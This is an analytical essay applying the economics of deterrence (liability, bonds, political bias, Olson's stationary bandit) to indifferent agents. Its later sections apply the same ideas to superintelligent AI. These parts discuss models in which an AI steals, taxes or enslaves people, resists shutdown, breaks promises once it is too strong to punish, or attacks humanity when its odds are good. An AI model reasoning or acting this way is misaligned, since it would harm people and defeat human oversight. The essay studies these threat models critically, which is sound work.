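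Some psychologists doubt that observers punish for the victim's sake. Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough thought that the design of earlier games might have encouraged people to punish. In 2013 they reported an experiment meant to avoid this. Victims of unfair treatment punished the offender, but witnesses did not, and mostly felt envy of the offender's gain.

Punishing can also benefit the punisher. In 2016 Jillian Jordan and her colleagues showed that people place more trust in someone who has punished a selfish act on another person's behalf. An indifferent observer who wants partners might therefore punish the mill for poisoning the farm. He would do it only in front of an audience that took it as a sign of good character.

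### Who needs to care?

The law can give an indifferent agent a reason to spare outsiders without relying on angry bystanders. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging people for the costs they impose on others. If the mill's owner must pay 40, the amount the farm loses, each time he dumps, he will dump only when it saves him more than that. An owner who gave the farm's losses the same weight as his own would do the same.

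Even people who don't care about each other might ban dumping in their river. Suppose everyone in a valley owns a mill and also a farm downstream of someone else's mill. A ban costs each of them 10 and saves each of them 40, so they all vote for it. But if the farms are across a border, the ban costs every voter 10 and saves them nothing, so they vote against it. They would also vote against it if the farms belonged to people who will live a century from now.

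The community would also need people to enforce the law, and an indifferent inspector does his job only while it pays better than working for the polluter. Shapira and Zingales suggest using self-interest here too, by rewarding insiders who report pollution. Their model is an American law against defrauding the government, which gives a successful informer 15% of the sanction. That would have been about $100 million from DuPont's 2017 settlement. One DuPont insider later admitted keeping quiet for a paycheck, and a reward of that size might have persuaded the insider to speak up, even with no more sympathy for the neighbours.

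So when outsiders have votes, or a claim that someone can make money by pursuing, an agent may have reason not to harm them even if nobody cares about them. When they have neither, someone has to help them at a personal loss. DuPont's neighbours had a claim but did not know it. They discovered it partly because a 3M employee told the EPA how dangerous PFOA might be. 3M then announced that it would stop making the chemical, which helped Bilott work out what had killed the Tennants' cattle. No law promised the employee a reward, and whistleblowers usually suffer greatly for speaking up.

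## What if someone else pays the penalty?

Suppose a company owns the mill and a hired manager runs it. Dumping the waste saves the company 10, and the manager gets a tenth of any saving as a bonus. The farmer always finds out and always wrecks the sluice, which costs the company 30. Dumping leaves the company 20 worse off before the bonus and the farm 40 worse off, but the manager gains 1 and loses nothing. If he cares about neither the farm nor the company, he dumps.

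Even a penalty of 300 would not stop the manager if the shareholders paid it. An indifferent agent counts only its own losses, so even a certain and severe response does not deter it if someone else bears the loss. To be deterred, the manager must bear a share himself. If the company docked his pay by a tenth of a penalty of 30, he would weigh a gain of 1 against a loss of 3, and would stop when the chance of a response was above one in three, just as an owner would. If it docked him by only a twentieth, the chance would have to be above two in three.

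A penalty can also come long after the decision. Most of the directors DuPont had in 1984 had retired or died before the company paid anything for its pollution.

### Too poor to punish

An owner who keeps all the gains can still escape part of the penalty if he cannot pay it in full. Economists call him judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he loses everything he has in both cases.

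Suppose a plant has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost its neighbours 100. A precaution that costs 3 would cut the chance to 5%. The precaution reduces the expected loss by 5, so it is worth taking. Courts make the owner pay for any accident, up to everything he has. If he has 100, the precaution reduces his expected payment by 5, so he takes it. But if he has only 20, it reduces his expected payment from 2 to 1, and he won't spend 3 to save 1. He takes the precaution only if he has more than 60.

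Concern for the neighbours could lead the owner with 20 to take the precaution, but it would have to be strong. The precaution saves them an expected 4 in losses that he could never repay, so he takes it only if he gives their losses a weight above 0.5.

Courts can give the same owner a stronger reason to take the precaution by making him pay only if he was careless. Taking it then frees him from all liability instead of just lowering the chance that he has to pay.

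| Owner's assets | Precaution saves him, if he pays for every accident | Precaution saves him, if he pays only when careless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 2 | 4 |
| 80 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 |

The precaution costs 3, so an owner with 40 takes it under the second rule but not under the first. An owner with 20 takes it under neither. But under the second rule, a careful owner pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. If his plant earns 4 after the cost of the precaution, he keeps it open, even though those accidents cost the neighbours 5 on average.

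### Companies that own companies

A rich company can make itself judgment-proof by putting its risky plant in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. Under limited liability, the parent can normally lose only what it has put into the subsidiary. A parent worth 1,000 that owns the plant through a subsidiary worth 20 has no more reason to take the precaution than the poor owner has.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, measured how much this matters, using a US Supreme Court ruling. Superfund, an American law passed in 1980, lets the government make those responsible for a toxic site clean it up, at an average cost of $43 million. Federal courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay if its subsidiary could not. In some regions, they held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. In others, they held the parent liable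 only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected the broader rule. Ordinary supervision of a subsidiary no longer made a parent liable, but a parent that ran the polluting site itself still was.

The ruling gave new protection to the parent companies of about half the plants in the sample and changed little for the rest. Akey and Appel compared the two groups between 1994 and 2003, using plants that had the same parent or released the same chemicals. Toxic releases into the ground, the main concern of Superfund, rose by 5% to 9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection, and by about 17% at plants with publicly traded parents. Releases did not rise at plants without a parent company, so a local boom or a change in public attitudes is an unlikely explanation.

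The plants did not measurably raise output or hire more people. But they made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-preventing changes to their production processes, so they seem to have saved money on precautions. The extra pollution came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries, whose parents were the most likely to have to pay under the old rule. Pollution rose about as much for chemicals known to harm people as for other chemicals.

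These percentages are rough, because plants report their own releases and about 85% of the records show no releases into the ground. The effect is also modest, perhaps because even after the ruling, other environmental laws applied to working plants and the subsidiaries could still lose their own assets.

### Insurance and bonds

A government can require the owner who has 20 to insure against the full loss of 100. A fair premium is 10 without the precaution and 5 with it, so spending 3 on the precaution now saves him 5 in premiums. He would not buy this policy voluntarily, since it costs 10 and without insurance he would expect to pay only 2.

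Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can tell whether the owner has taken the precaution. Shavell notes that an insurer can easily check whether a safety device is in place, but may struggle to tell how well a firm trains its staff. If the insurer cannot tell, the premium is the same either way and the precaution saves the owner nothing. An owner with 80, who without insurance would have taken the precaution to protect his own money, then no longer takes it. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) adds that such requirements can also shut out firms that have few assets but whose business is worth having.

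A bond is a simpler arrangement, in which a firm puts up money, or a guarantee from an insurer, that is forfeited if the firm fails to clean up. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when Texas required a bond from every oil and gas producer. Before that, a small producer could leave behind an unplugged spent well that might contaminate groundwater, and escape the cost through bankruptcy. The legislature passed the law in 2001, and it took effect for each firm at its annual licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003.

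Of the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left the industry that year, up from about 17% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Boomhower also found that the environmental record improved greatly.

| Outcome in Texas | Change after the law |
| --- | --- |
| Unplugged wells left behind by departing firms, per lease | −65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | −25% |
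| Blowouts, per active drilling rig | −69% |

When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas) shrank to 51%, and the result for unplugged wells hardly changed. Violations fell among small drillers but not large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The judgment-proof problem predicts this, because large firms already had enough to lose.

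The drillers with the worst records left, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, so the improvement does not mean that every careless owner became careful. It makes little difference to the neighbours whether a bond reforms a careless firm or drives it out, but a bond that is too large would also drive out careful firms that cannot afford it.

In practice, bonds are more often too small. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that a company with 100 or more wells had to post only $250,000, although plugging and cleaning up a typical abandoned well cost $20,000 to $40,000. A company with 100 spent wells and nothing else to lose could therefore avoid at least $2 million in cleanup costs by abandoning them all, and would forfeit only the $250,000 bond. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with plugging costs in 13 states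 and found that the bonds were below the average cost in 11.

A firm that has something to lose can sell its old wells to one that doesn't. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to low-revenue firms. Transferred wells later produced about as much as other wells but were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). Evasion may not explain the whole gap, since some buyers may be able to run old wells more cheaply and so keep them open longer.

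In *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans* (Resources), Armitage recommends requiring an adequate bond from the start of a well's life. At that point the firm still expects to earn money from the well and cannot drill without posting the bond. Once the well is nearly dry, demanding more money may just push the firm into bankruptcy sooner.

### Making managers pay

The law can also hold those who control a company liable for the harm it causes. According to Shavell, making a parent company pay for harm caused by its subsidiary reduces risk to the extent that the parent has assets at stake and can control what the subsidiary does. This liability has little effect when the parent is also nearly bankrupt.

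Fining the mill's manager personally raises a similar problem. If he has only 5, a fine of 30 costs him 5, which would easily outweigh a bonus of 1 if the farmer always responded. But the company may reimburse him. Suppose the manager faces a 10% chance of a fine of 30 and there is no other penalty. Dumping saves the company 10, and paying his fines would cost it 3 on average, so an indifferent company promises to pay them, and the shareholders bear the penalty again.

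A company cannot serve a manager's prison sentence. Shavell mentions imprisonment as a way to deter people who have too little money to lose, though it is expensive for society. It also requires proof of who decided what, which is hard to get when a committee decides and the harm appears decades later.

Too much personal liability can make managers refuse risks worth taking. Suppose a new process would earn the company 100 and has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 200. It is worth 80 on average. A manager who gets a tenth of the profit but must pay for the whole loss expects to gain 10 and lose 20, so he turns it down. If he paid a tenth of the loss, he would expect to lose only 2 and would accept.

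### Leaders and wars

Political leaders often have the manager's incentives on a much larger scale, because soldiers and taxpayers bear most of the cost of a war. The economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli model this in *Political Bias and War* (2007). In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war between them. Fighting destroys 10% of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40% of what the loser had.

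A country that attacks expects to gain 0.5 × 40 = 20 and to lose 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30, so on average it ends up 10 worse off. Suppose its leader owns a tenth of its wealth and therefore expects to lose 3 from an attack. If he also gets a tenth of whatever the country wins, he expects to gain only 2, so he does not attack. If he gets 30% of the winnings, he expects to gain 6, so he attacks.

Jackson and Morelli call the ratio of the two shares "political bias". It is 1 for the first leader and 3 for the second, and with these numbers a leader attacks when it is above 1.5. The winnings may be power, fame or votes as well as money. A leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1 and be more cautious than his country's interests require.

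Bias does not always lead to war, because the other side may pay to avoid it. In the example, a country with an unbiased leader would pay up to 10 for peace. A leader with a bias of 3 expects to gain 3 from the war after subtracting his losses. He keeps 30% of any payment, so 10 is just enough to match that gain. If both leaders have a bias of 3, each would rather fight than pay, so no payment can prevent the war.

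Citizens may therefore gain by choosing a leader who is too ready to fight, as long as the other country does not do the same. Their country would receive 10 without a war, whereas it would receive nothing under an unbiased leader. A bad-tempered farmer is hard to exploit for the same reason. In the model, two countries with unbiased leaders never fight if they can pay each other and rely on the payment to secure peace. Jackson and Morelli suggest that this could explain why democracies rarely fight each other, if democratic leaders tend to be less biased.

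### Legislators and their sons

This is hard to test directly, since leaders who gain from wars may also sincerely believe in them. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) examines a case in which the personal risk attached to a decision varied almost at random. During the two world wars and the wars in Korea and Vietnam, the US Congress voted repeatedly on conscription, which applied to men within certain ages. Legislators with a son of that age risked losing him, a risk that those with a daughter of the same age did not face.

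McGuirk and colleagues matched votes from 1917 to 1974 with information about the families of 2,287 legislators. Legislators with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription than those with draft-age daughters, a considerable difference given that average support was 58%. On other military questions, legislators with draft-age sons were no less likely to vote with well-known supporters of war.

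Legislators' support for conscription was 12.7 points higher one year after their youngest son became too old for the draft than one year before. This is evidence against the explanation that having a son at risk taught legislators more about what the draft did to families in general. A legislator who had learned to worry about other people's sons should have kept worrying about them after their own son was too old to be drafted.

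During the First World War, when conscription was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election, apparently because some of them had protected their sons.

The votes show that what legislators stood to lose personally affected a decision about war. They do not show which side was right, since a draft may be justified, or that legislators were indifferent to soldiers, only that they cared more about their own sons. A legislator who cared about no one else would have voted the same way whether his child was a son or a daughter, unless he expected to lose something himself if the son was drafted. Making leaders' families share the danger of a war therefore restrains leaders who love their families, but an indifferent leader would have to be in danger himself.

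### Punishing the wrong party

A victim who doesn't know who harmed him may also punish the wrong person. Suppose ten mills stand upstream of the farm and the farmer cannot tell which one fouled the river. If he wrecks one mill's sluice at random, the guilty owner has a 10% chance of losing 30, which is far too low to deter him.

The farmer could wreck all ten sluices if anyone dumps. An owner who dumps then loses 30 for certain, but he also loses 30 if he carts his waste away and somebody else dumps. Dumping saves him 10, so he stops only if the chance that somebody else dumps is below two in three. With nine other mills, the chance is higher than that if each of them dumps about 12% of the time. Wrecking ten sluices would also cost the farmer 50, more than the 40 he loses when the river is fouled. Punishing a whole group makes more sense when its members can restrain each other, as Boston's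 police hoped the gangs would.

An indifferent owner may even gain from the farmer's mistake. Suppose there are two mills, the farmer always wrecks the sluice of the one he suspects, and an owner gains 15 in extra business when his rival's mill is out of action. If the farmer identifies the culprit with probability a, dumping is worth

10 − 30a + 15(1 − a) = 25 − 45a

and the farmer has to be right more than 56% of the time to deter it. If the owner gained nothing from his rival's trouble, 33% would be enough. When the farmer is right less than a third of the time, a response that does twice as much damage makes dumping more attractive, because the rival is more likely to suffer it. An owner who can plant false evidence against his rival might therefore dump even if dumping saved him nothing.

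Someone who hires another person to do harm can escape punishment even when the victim catches the person who did it. Suppose the mill's owner hires a carter to tip the waste into the river at night, and the farmer can punish only the carter. But if the carter has a 50% chance of losing 30, he will want at least 15 for the job. That is more than the 10 the owner saves, so the threat to the carter also deters the owner.

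But this works only if the carter knows the risk and has 30 to lose. If he has only 5, he will do the job for 2.5, or for 5 even if he is certain to be caught, so it is in the owner's interest to hire him. Likewise, a government that wants to attack its neighbour without suffering the reprisals can arm a militia of poor or devoted men. The neighbour then bombs the militia and the villages around it, and a government indifferent to both loses only the weapons it supplied.

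### Penalties aimed at leaders

Trade sanctions against a country have the same weakness as a fine on the manager's company. The leader who owned a tenth of his country's wealth and got 30% of the winnings expected to be 3 better off by attacking. Suppose other countries threaten an embargo that would cost his country another 20. His share of that is 2, so he still attacks, even though his country's expected loss is now 30 in all. If they could instead take 4 from him personally, he would not attack.

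To do this, they need to find something he values and be able to reach it. A leader who expects sanctions can bring his money home beforehand. One who controls the treasury can take 4 from it to replace what he lost abroad, so his citizens pay after all. Like any other threat, this one works only if he believes he will keep his money if he stays at peace.

The threat of prison is harder to pass on to taxpayers, but it can prolong a war that has already begun. Suppose a leader is losing and will go to prison if he surrenders. He counts prison as a loss of 20 units. Fighting for another year would do his country 10 units of harm, of which he would bear 1, and would give him a 10% chance of avoiding prison. That chance is worth 2 units to him, so he fights on.

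## What if no one is strong enough to punish the agent?

Fines, lawsuits and bonds work only if somebody can make the agent pay. In section 3 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagines creatures that live among us and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment, however badly we provoked them. Hume thinks the laws of humanity would require us to give them "gentle usage", but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. They would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our compassion and kindness would hold us back.

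Hume thought people already had this kind of power over animals. He also wrote that Europeans had felt so superior to the Indians that they threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity" in dealing with them. His example suggests that relying on gentle treatment gives the weak little protection, even from people who are capable of compassion.

An indifferent agent has no compassion, so Hume's creatures are safe from it only while they are more useful to it unharmed than harmed. A farmer who does not care about his cows still feeds them for their milk, but he sends them to slaughter when the milk sells for less than the hay costs.

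### People with nothing to offer

Gauthier's constrained maximizer keeps its agreements so that other people will cooperate with it. It has no such reason to restrain itself towards someone whose cooperation would not benefit it. Gauthier accepted this in *Morals by Agreement*, where he wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

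People with something to offer are not necessarily safe either. Like the raider, a strong landowner cooperates with a weaker neighbour only while cooperation brings him more than plunder would. If the neighbour goes lame and has less to offer, the landowner may take his field.

Contractarians, who base morality on an agreement, have a partial reply. The philosopher Eggers points out that the agreement in theories like Gauthier's is purely hypothetical, so these theories do not exclude babies or comatose patients for being unable to consent. But this does not help those who would have nothing to offer even if they could consent. Other contract theories include the weak more easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism, John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon assume that people are committed to justifying their moral rules to each other. But an agent with that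 commitment already has what Schmidtz calls respect, so we cannot use these theories to work out what an indifferent agent would do.

In a 1990 article, the philosopher Allen Buchanan criticized Gauthier's kind of theory, which he calls "justice as reciprocity" (reprinted in Farrelly 2004, *Contemporary Political Theory*). He objects that it gives no rights to people who cannot contribute. He thinks that people's basic rights depend on what they are, whether or not they are useful to anyone.

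Buchanan also argues that whether people can contribute depends partly on how their society organizes its work. Someone who cannot read might contribute fully in a village of herders but contribute little in an economy based on office work. Whoever chooses the system therefore helps decide who can contribute, and we cannot use a theory that covers only contributors to judge whether that choice was fair.

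His first objection is about what people deserve, and an indifferent agent would ignore it. The second also affects what such an agent would do, because a strong agent can make others weak. If it loses 5 by disarming its neighbours but can then take 20 from them, it will disarm them.

### The stationary bandit

In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson explained why a bandit who could take everything might choose not to. Roving bandits take all they find, since the next gang would get anything they left. Villagers who expect this have little reason to grow more than they can hide. But a bandit strong enough to keep the other gangs out can settle down and take a share of each harvest. If he leaves the villagers enough to make planting worthwhile, he ends up with more than he would by taking everything. Olson's example was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, who taxed people heavily but suppressed a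 roving bandit known as White Wolf. Feng's subjects seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits.

Suppose a village produces 100 a year if nobody takes anything, and its output falls by 1 for every percentage point the bandit takes.

| Share taken | Village produces | Bandit gets | Villagers keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |

An indifferent bandit takes half because that gives him the most. He has no reason to take less, even though at 20% he would lose only 9 and the villagers would gain 39.

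Taking a share also gives him a reason not to damage the village in other ways. Suppose the mill's owner could tax the farm downstream. Dumping his waste still saves him 10 and costs the farm 40, so he carts the waste away if his tax takes more than a quarter of the crop. A caring owner did the same when he gave the farm's losses a weight above 0.25. Olson called this kind of stake an "encompassing interest".

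The bandit has this stake only if he expects to stay. A ruler who thinks a rival will overthrow him next year has the same reason as a roving bandit to take everything now.

### A superintelligence that wants zinc

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies Olson's idea to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. In Thompson's example, the AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI must buy it or steal it. Thompson asks what the AI would do as people's position weakens.

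Thompson starts with a government that can still punish the AI. As with the farmer's threat to wreck the sluice, the threat is credible only if people would lose less by punishing a theft than by letting it pass. If it is credible, the AI buys the zinc. Otherwise, it steals it. An AI that knew this might steal a little at a time, since people who judged each theft separately would never find one worth punishing. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some theft, just as societies tolerate some crime.

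Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it steals too much, people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory, so it limits what it takes. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It works only if the AIs do not collude and some rival would take less. It also protects only what people can take with them, because an AI that wants the ore in the ground loses nothing when the miners leave.

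In Thompson's third case, there is one dominant AI and people cannot escape it. The AI can seize everything now, which leaves people with little ability or reason to produce more, or it can tax them every year. Let S be what it gets by seizing everything, s what it gets in each later year, T the yearly tax and d its yearly discount factor. Taxing is at least as good as seizing when

T/(1 − d) ≥ S + sd/(1 − d)

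which simplifies to

d ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Suppose seizing everything yields 100 now and 10 a year afterwards, while taxing yields 30 a year. The AI then taxes people if its discount factor is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. At 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and seizing 190, while at 0.7, taxing is worth 100 and seizing about 123. As in the repeated games between equals, a patient enough AI holds back, but here people do not have to punish it, because they produce less once they are ruined.

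Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But even a long-lived AI may discount the future heavily if it fears losing control of the people it taxes. If it has a discount factor of 0.99 but a 25% chance each year of losing them to a rival, its effective discount factor is about 0.74, and it seizes everything.

The agent may also have a better use for the wealth. If it can invest what it seizes and earn 30% a year, a gain of 1 next year is worth only 1/1.3, or about 0.77, today. It will then seize everything no matter how long it expects to live. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) makes the related argument that goal-driven systems will prefer to get resources sooner, because they can then use them for longer and stop others from getting them first.

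Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, since such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because an impatient AI that is already dominant would take everything. That is a good reason not to make a dominant AI impatient, but it is a weaker objection to the proposal, which is meant to stop an AI from becoming dominant.

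### A rational slave-owner

Thompson accepts that his patient monopolist might be a slave-owner. It would own what people produced without paying them for it, and would give them food, healthcare and education only if this increased what it could take. He argues that self-interest would still protect them from "gratuitous cruelty".

But an indifferent agent would still treat people cruelly when it was profitable. Suppose a slave produces 10 a year if his owner treats him well, and 16 a year if the owner works him so hard that he dies after five years. If a replacement costs 20, the harsh treatment yields 16 − 20/5 = 12 a year, so an indifferent owner chooses it. If a replacement costs 40, the harsh treatment yields only 8 a year, so he treats the slave well. Caribbean sugar planters often worked people to death while the Atlantic slave trade kept supplying new captives.

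Thompson's last AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to leave people enough to produce more. But people who expect it to rob them can produce just enough for themselves. The AI cannot steal zinc they have not mined, so it gets more by paying them in advance. Suppose the zinc is worth 20 to the AI on delivery, after subtracting the price, and the AI could get 15 now by ignoring people and doing something else. It pays in advance if it values a gain at delivery at least 75% as much as the same gain now. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

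In his own payoffs, people who sell on credit do as well as in ordinary trade and better than under the taxing monopolist, although he presents this as the bleakest case. The result depends on leaving out the option of torturing the miners until they dig, which an AI that nobody can punish would presumably have. Refusing to work would then protect the miners only if they could bear the torture for longer than the AI found it worthwhile.

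### When people cost more than they produce

In the tax example, the AI's income fell to 10 a year after it seized everything, because it needed people to work the mines. If it can run the mines itself, it loses less by ruining those people.

| Yearly income after seizing everything | The AI taxes people if its discount factor is at least |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
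| 30 or more | never |

Once the AI can get 30 a year without people, its patience does not help them. If it can get 50 a year without them, patience makes seizing more attractive, because the AI gets the extra 20 every year indefinitely.

Thompson replies that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. An AI might be better than people at mining and still leave the mining to them, because its time is more valuable when spent designing spacecraft. He is right that human labour could remain useful in this way for a long time. But people also use land, energy and materials that the AI could use for something else.

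Suppose a miner produces zinc worth 12 a year and lives on land and energy that the AI could use to make goods worth 10 a year. The AI gains 2 a year by keeping the miner. If better machines let it make goods worth 50 from the same land and energy, it loses 38 a year by keeping the miner, although the zinc is worth as much as before. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but farmers stopped keeping most of them, partly because the land that fed the horses could grow something more valuable.

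Even before the land becomes more valuable, the AI gains by replacing the miner if it can build a machine that does the same work and uses land and energy worth only 3 a year to the AI.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect of something else, as the mill harms the farm. He suggests people could pay it to stop, and would offer more if the harm were worse. But if they have nothing it wants, it is hard to see what they would pay with. If they do have something it wants, an AI that nobody can punish might just take it.

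Hume imagined a similar case in the *Enquiry*, in which each being could survive and reproduce without help. He thought such a being would love only itself and put itself before all others as far as its power allowed, since it would have no use for mutual restraint.

Thompson shows that great strength and indifference do not by themselves lead to ruin. But he goes too far in concluding that the worst can happen only if the AI is also impatient, because this assumes that people always produce more for the AI than it could get without them.

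### Are AI systems indifferent agents?

Whether actual AI systems are indifferent agents is a separate question, but people have long worried that they might be. Omohundro (2008) argued that without special precautions, a goal-driven robot would try to acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety", even though nobody had programmed it to.

His 2013 example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It cannot play if somebody unplugs it, so it resists, and it may kill a person who keeps trying. It can use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it robs banks. It may kill without hating anyone, because nothing in its goal counts against murder.

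Omohundro compares the robot to a "paranoid human sociopath" and points out that laws usually keep human sociopaths from causing harm. He recommends giving machines cooperative goals as well as making laws for them. Laws alone would be enough only for a robot that the police could stop.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) thinks there are only two realistic ways an AI could do something as difficult as running an innovative company for years. It might search for actions that achieve its goals, or it might imitate skilled people. An AI that searches will use any means that work unless its programmers find a way to prevent this. If they try to teach it that lying is bad, it may learn only that getting caught is bad. An AI that imitates people is not ruthless by default, because most people are not.

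Byrnes thinks today's language models get almost all their abilities from imitating people, but he expects a superintelligence to get its abilities from search. A reader objected that companies increasingly train language models by rewarding success, and that a model that started out imitating people might keep human-like goals as this training made it more capable. Byrnes's argument is more convincing for systems that learn only from reward than for systems that combine reward with imitation. If the reader is right, a future AI might care about people to some degree, and the calculations for an indifferent agent would not apply to it.

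### Promises made while weak

An AI that will later be too strong to punish may still be weak enough to bargain with now. People could agree not to shut it down if it promised to leave them a share of the universe's resources. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against accepting such a promise from an indifferent AI.

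People sometimes keep promises even when they would be better off breaking them. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution gave humans a general dislike of cheating because that was easier than giving them the ability to work out when their reputation was at stake. They see no reason to expect an AI to acquire the same shortcut. Without it, a superintelligence would keep its promise only if someone could punish it for breaking it, and by then nobody could. Some European settlers in America similarly broke their treaties with Native American tribes and took the land once the tribes could no longer resist.

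The AI would have a strong reason to make an honest deal with humanity if a reckless company were about to build another superintelligence that would destroy them both. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the AI might then be able to bind itself to the deal, but they argue that people could not tell whether it had.

They compare this to buying a used car. If a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, you should buy only if the chance that it works is above 80%. A dishonest dealer who sees that you cannot tell a working car from a broken one will sell you a broken one.

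A promise can affect what the AI does later only if people would have refused to release an AI that was going to break the promise. Otherwise, once the AI is in control, it can conclude that they would have released it anyway, so it has no reason to keep the promise.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe computer programs that solve this problem by reading each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages. Two superintelligences might be able to make deals in a similar way. But people cannot read an AI's mind well enough to predict what a smarter version of it will do. Gauthier's constrained maximizer faced an easier version of this problem among people who could not tell honest partners from cheats.

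Even a sincere promise not to harm others may not restrain an agent once it becomes much more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four, and a superintelligence may regard its weaker predecessor's promises the same way.

These arguments are persuasive about an AI that no longer needs people. They do not apply to Thompson's patient monopolist, because it spares people for what they produce and does not have to remember a promise to do so.

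### An agent that might lose

So far the agent has been either weak enough to punish or certain to win. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers an AI that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. Such an AI is less dangerous than a stronger one because an attack is less likely to succeed and because the AI has less reason to attack. Shulman argues that its choice depends on how much it values cooperation compared with winning and with losing a conflict.

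Let W be the value of winning, L the value of losing and C the value of cooperating. An AI that has a chance p of winning attacks when

pW + (1 − p)L > C

which simplifies to

p > (C − L)/(W − L)

Suppose the agent values winning at 100, losing at 0 and cooperating at 40. It will attack only if its chance of winning is above 40%. If people mean to shut it down whatever it does, cooperating is worth 0 to it, and it will attack however small its chance of winning.

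Whether an AI would attack also depends on its goals. Suppose people offer it 1% of the world's resources in return for peace. To an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, the offer might be worth only 1% as much as winning, since it could make a hundred times as many paperclips with all the resources. It would then attack if it had more than a 1% chance of winning. To an AI with a modest goal, such as keeping one temple standing, the same offer might be worth 95% as much as winning, so it would attack only if it had more than a 95% chance.

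Shulman suggests that if people cannot build AIs that are reliably safe, they could at least build AIs whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy. People could also make a credible commitment to narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could win by fighting.

The second suggestion is harder to carry out. People might offer 40 while an AI is threatening them, then take it back once they have built better defences. If the AI expects this, the offer is worth less than 40 to it. The AI would also find it hard to promise believably that it will stay peaceful when it becomes stronger.

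### When power is shifting

Political scientists have studied this difficulty as a cause of war. James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war is destructive, there should always be a way to divide what is at stake that both sides prefer to fighting. They may still fight because they disagree about who would win, or because they cannot trust each other to keep to the agreement. The second reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a bargain but one of them will later have a reason to break it.

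Suppose people and an AI have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year, and both value the two years equally. If they fight this year, people have an 80% chance of winning. The fighting destroys a tenth of the two-year total, and the winner takes the remaining 180. So people expect 0.8 × 180 = 144 from war and the AI expects 36.

By next year the AI will be stronger, and it will be the side with an 80% chance of winning a war. It could then expect 0.8 × 90 = 72 from fighting, so it would accept no less, and people would get at most 28. Even if the AI lets them have everything this year, peace gets them at most 128 in total, so they do better by attacking now.

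| | People get | AI gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War this year | 144 | 36 |
| Peace, and the AI uses its strength next year | at most 128 | at least 72 |
| Peace, with people taking everything this year and half next year | 150 | 50 |

The last bargain is better than war for both the AI and people. But next year the AI will have a reason to demand 72 instead of 50. It is worse off now because people cannot hold it to its promise.

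Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power cause this problem. If people's chance of winning fell only to 50%, the AI would demand at least 45 next year. People could then get up to 155 in total by keeping the peace, more than the 144 they expect from war. In this example, the bargain fails only if their chance falls below about 38%. An AI that grew stronger slowly might therefore be easier to keep peace with than one that grew stronger suddenly, even if both ended up equally strong.

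The AI can anticipate the attack, so it has a reason to hide how fast it is growing or to strike before people do. Hobbes named distrust as a cause of quarrel, and it can lead to war even when neither side is getting stronger.

Suppose two equally strong sides can share 100 peacefully or fight a war that destroys 10. If whoever strikes first has a 60% chance of winning, a surprise attack is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54. Each side therefore needs at least 54 to accept peace. Together they need 108, but there is only 100 to share, so no division can satisfy both.

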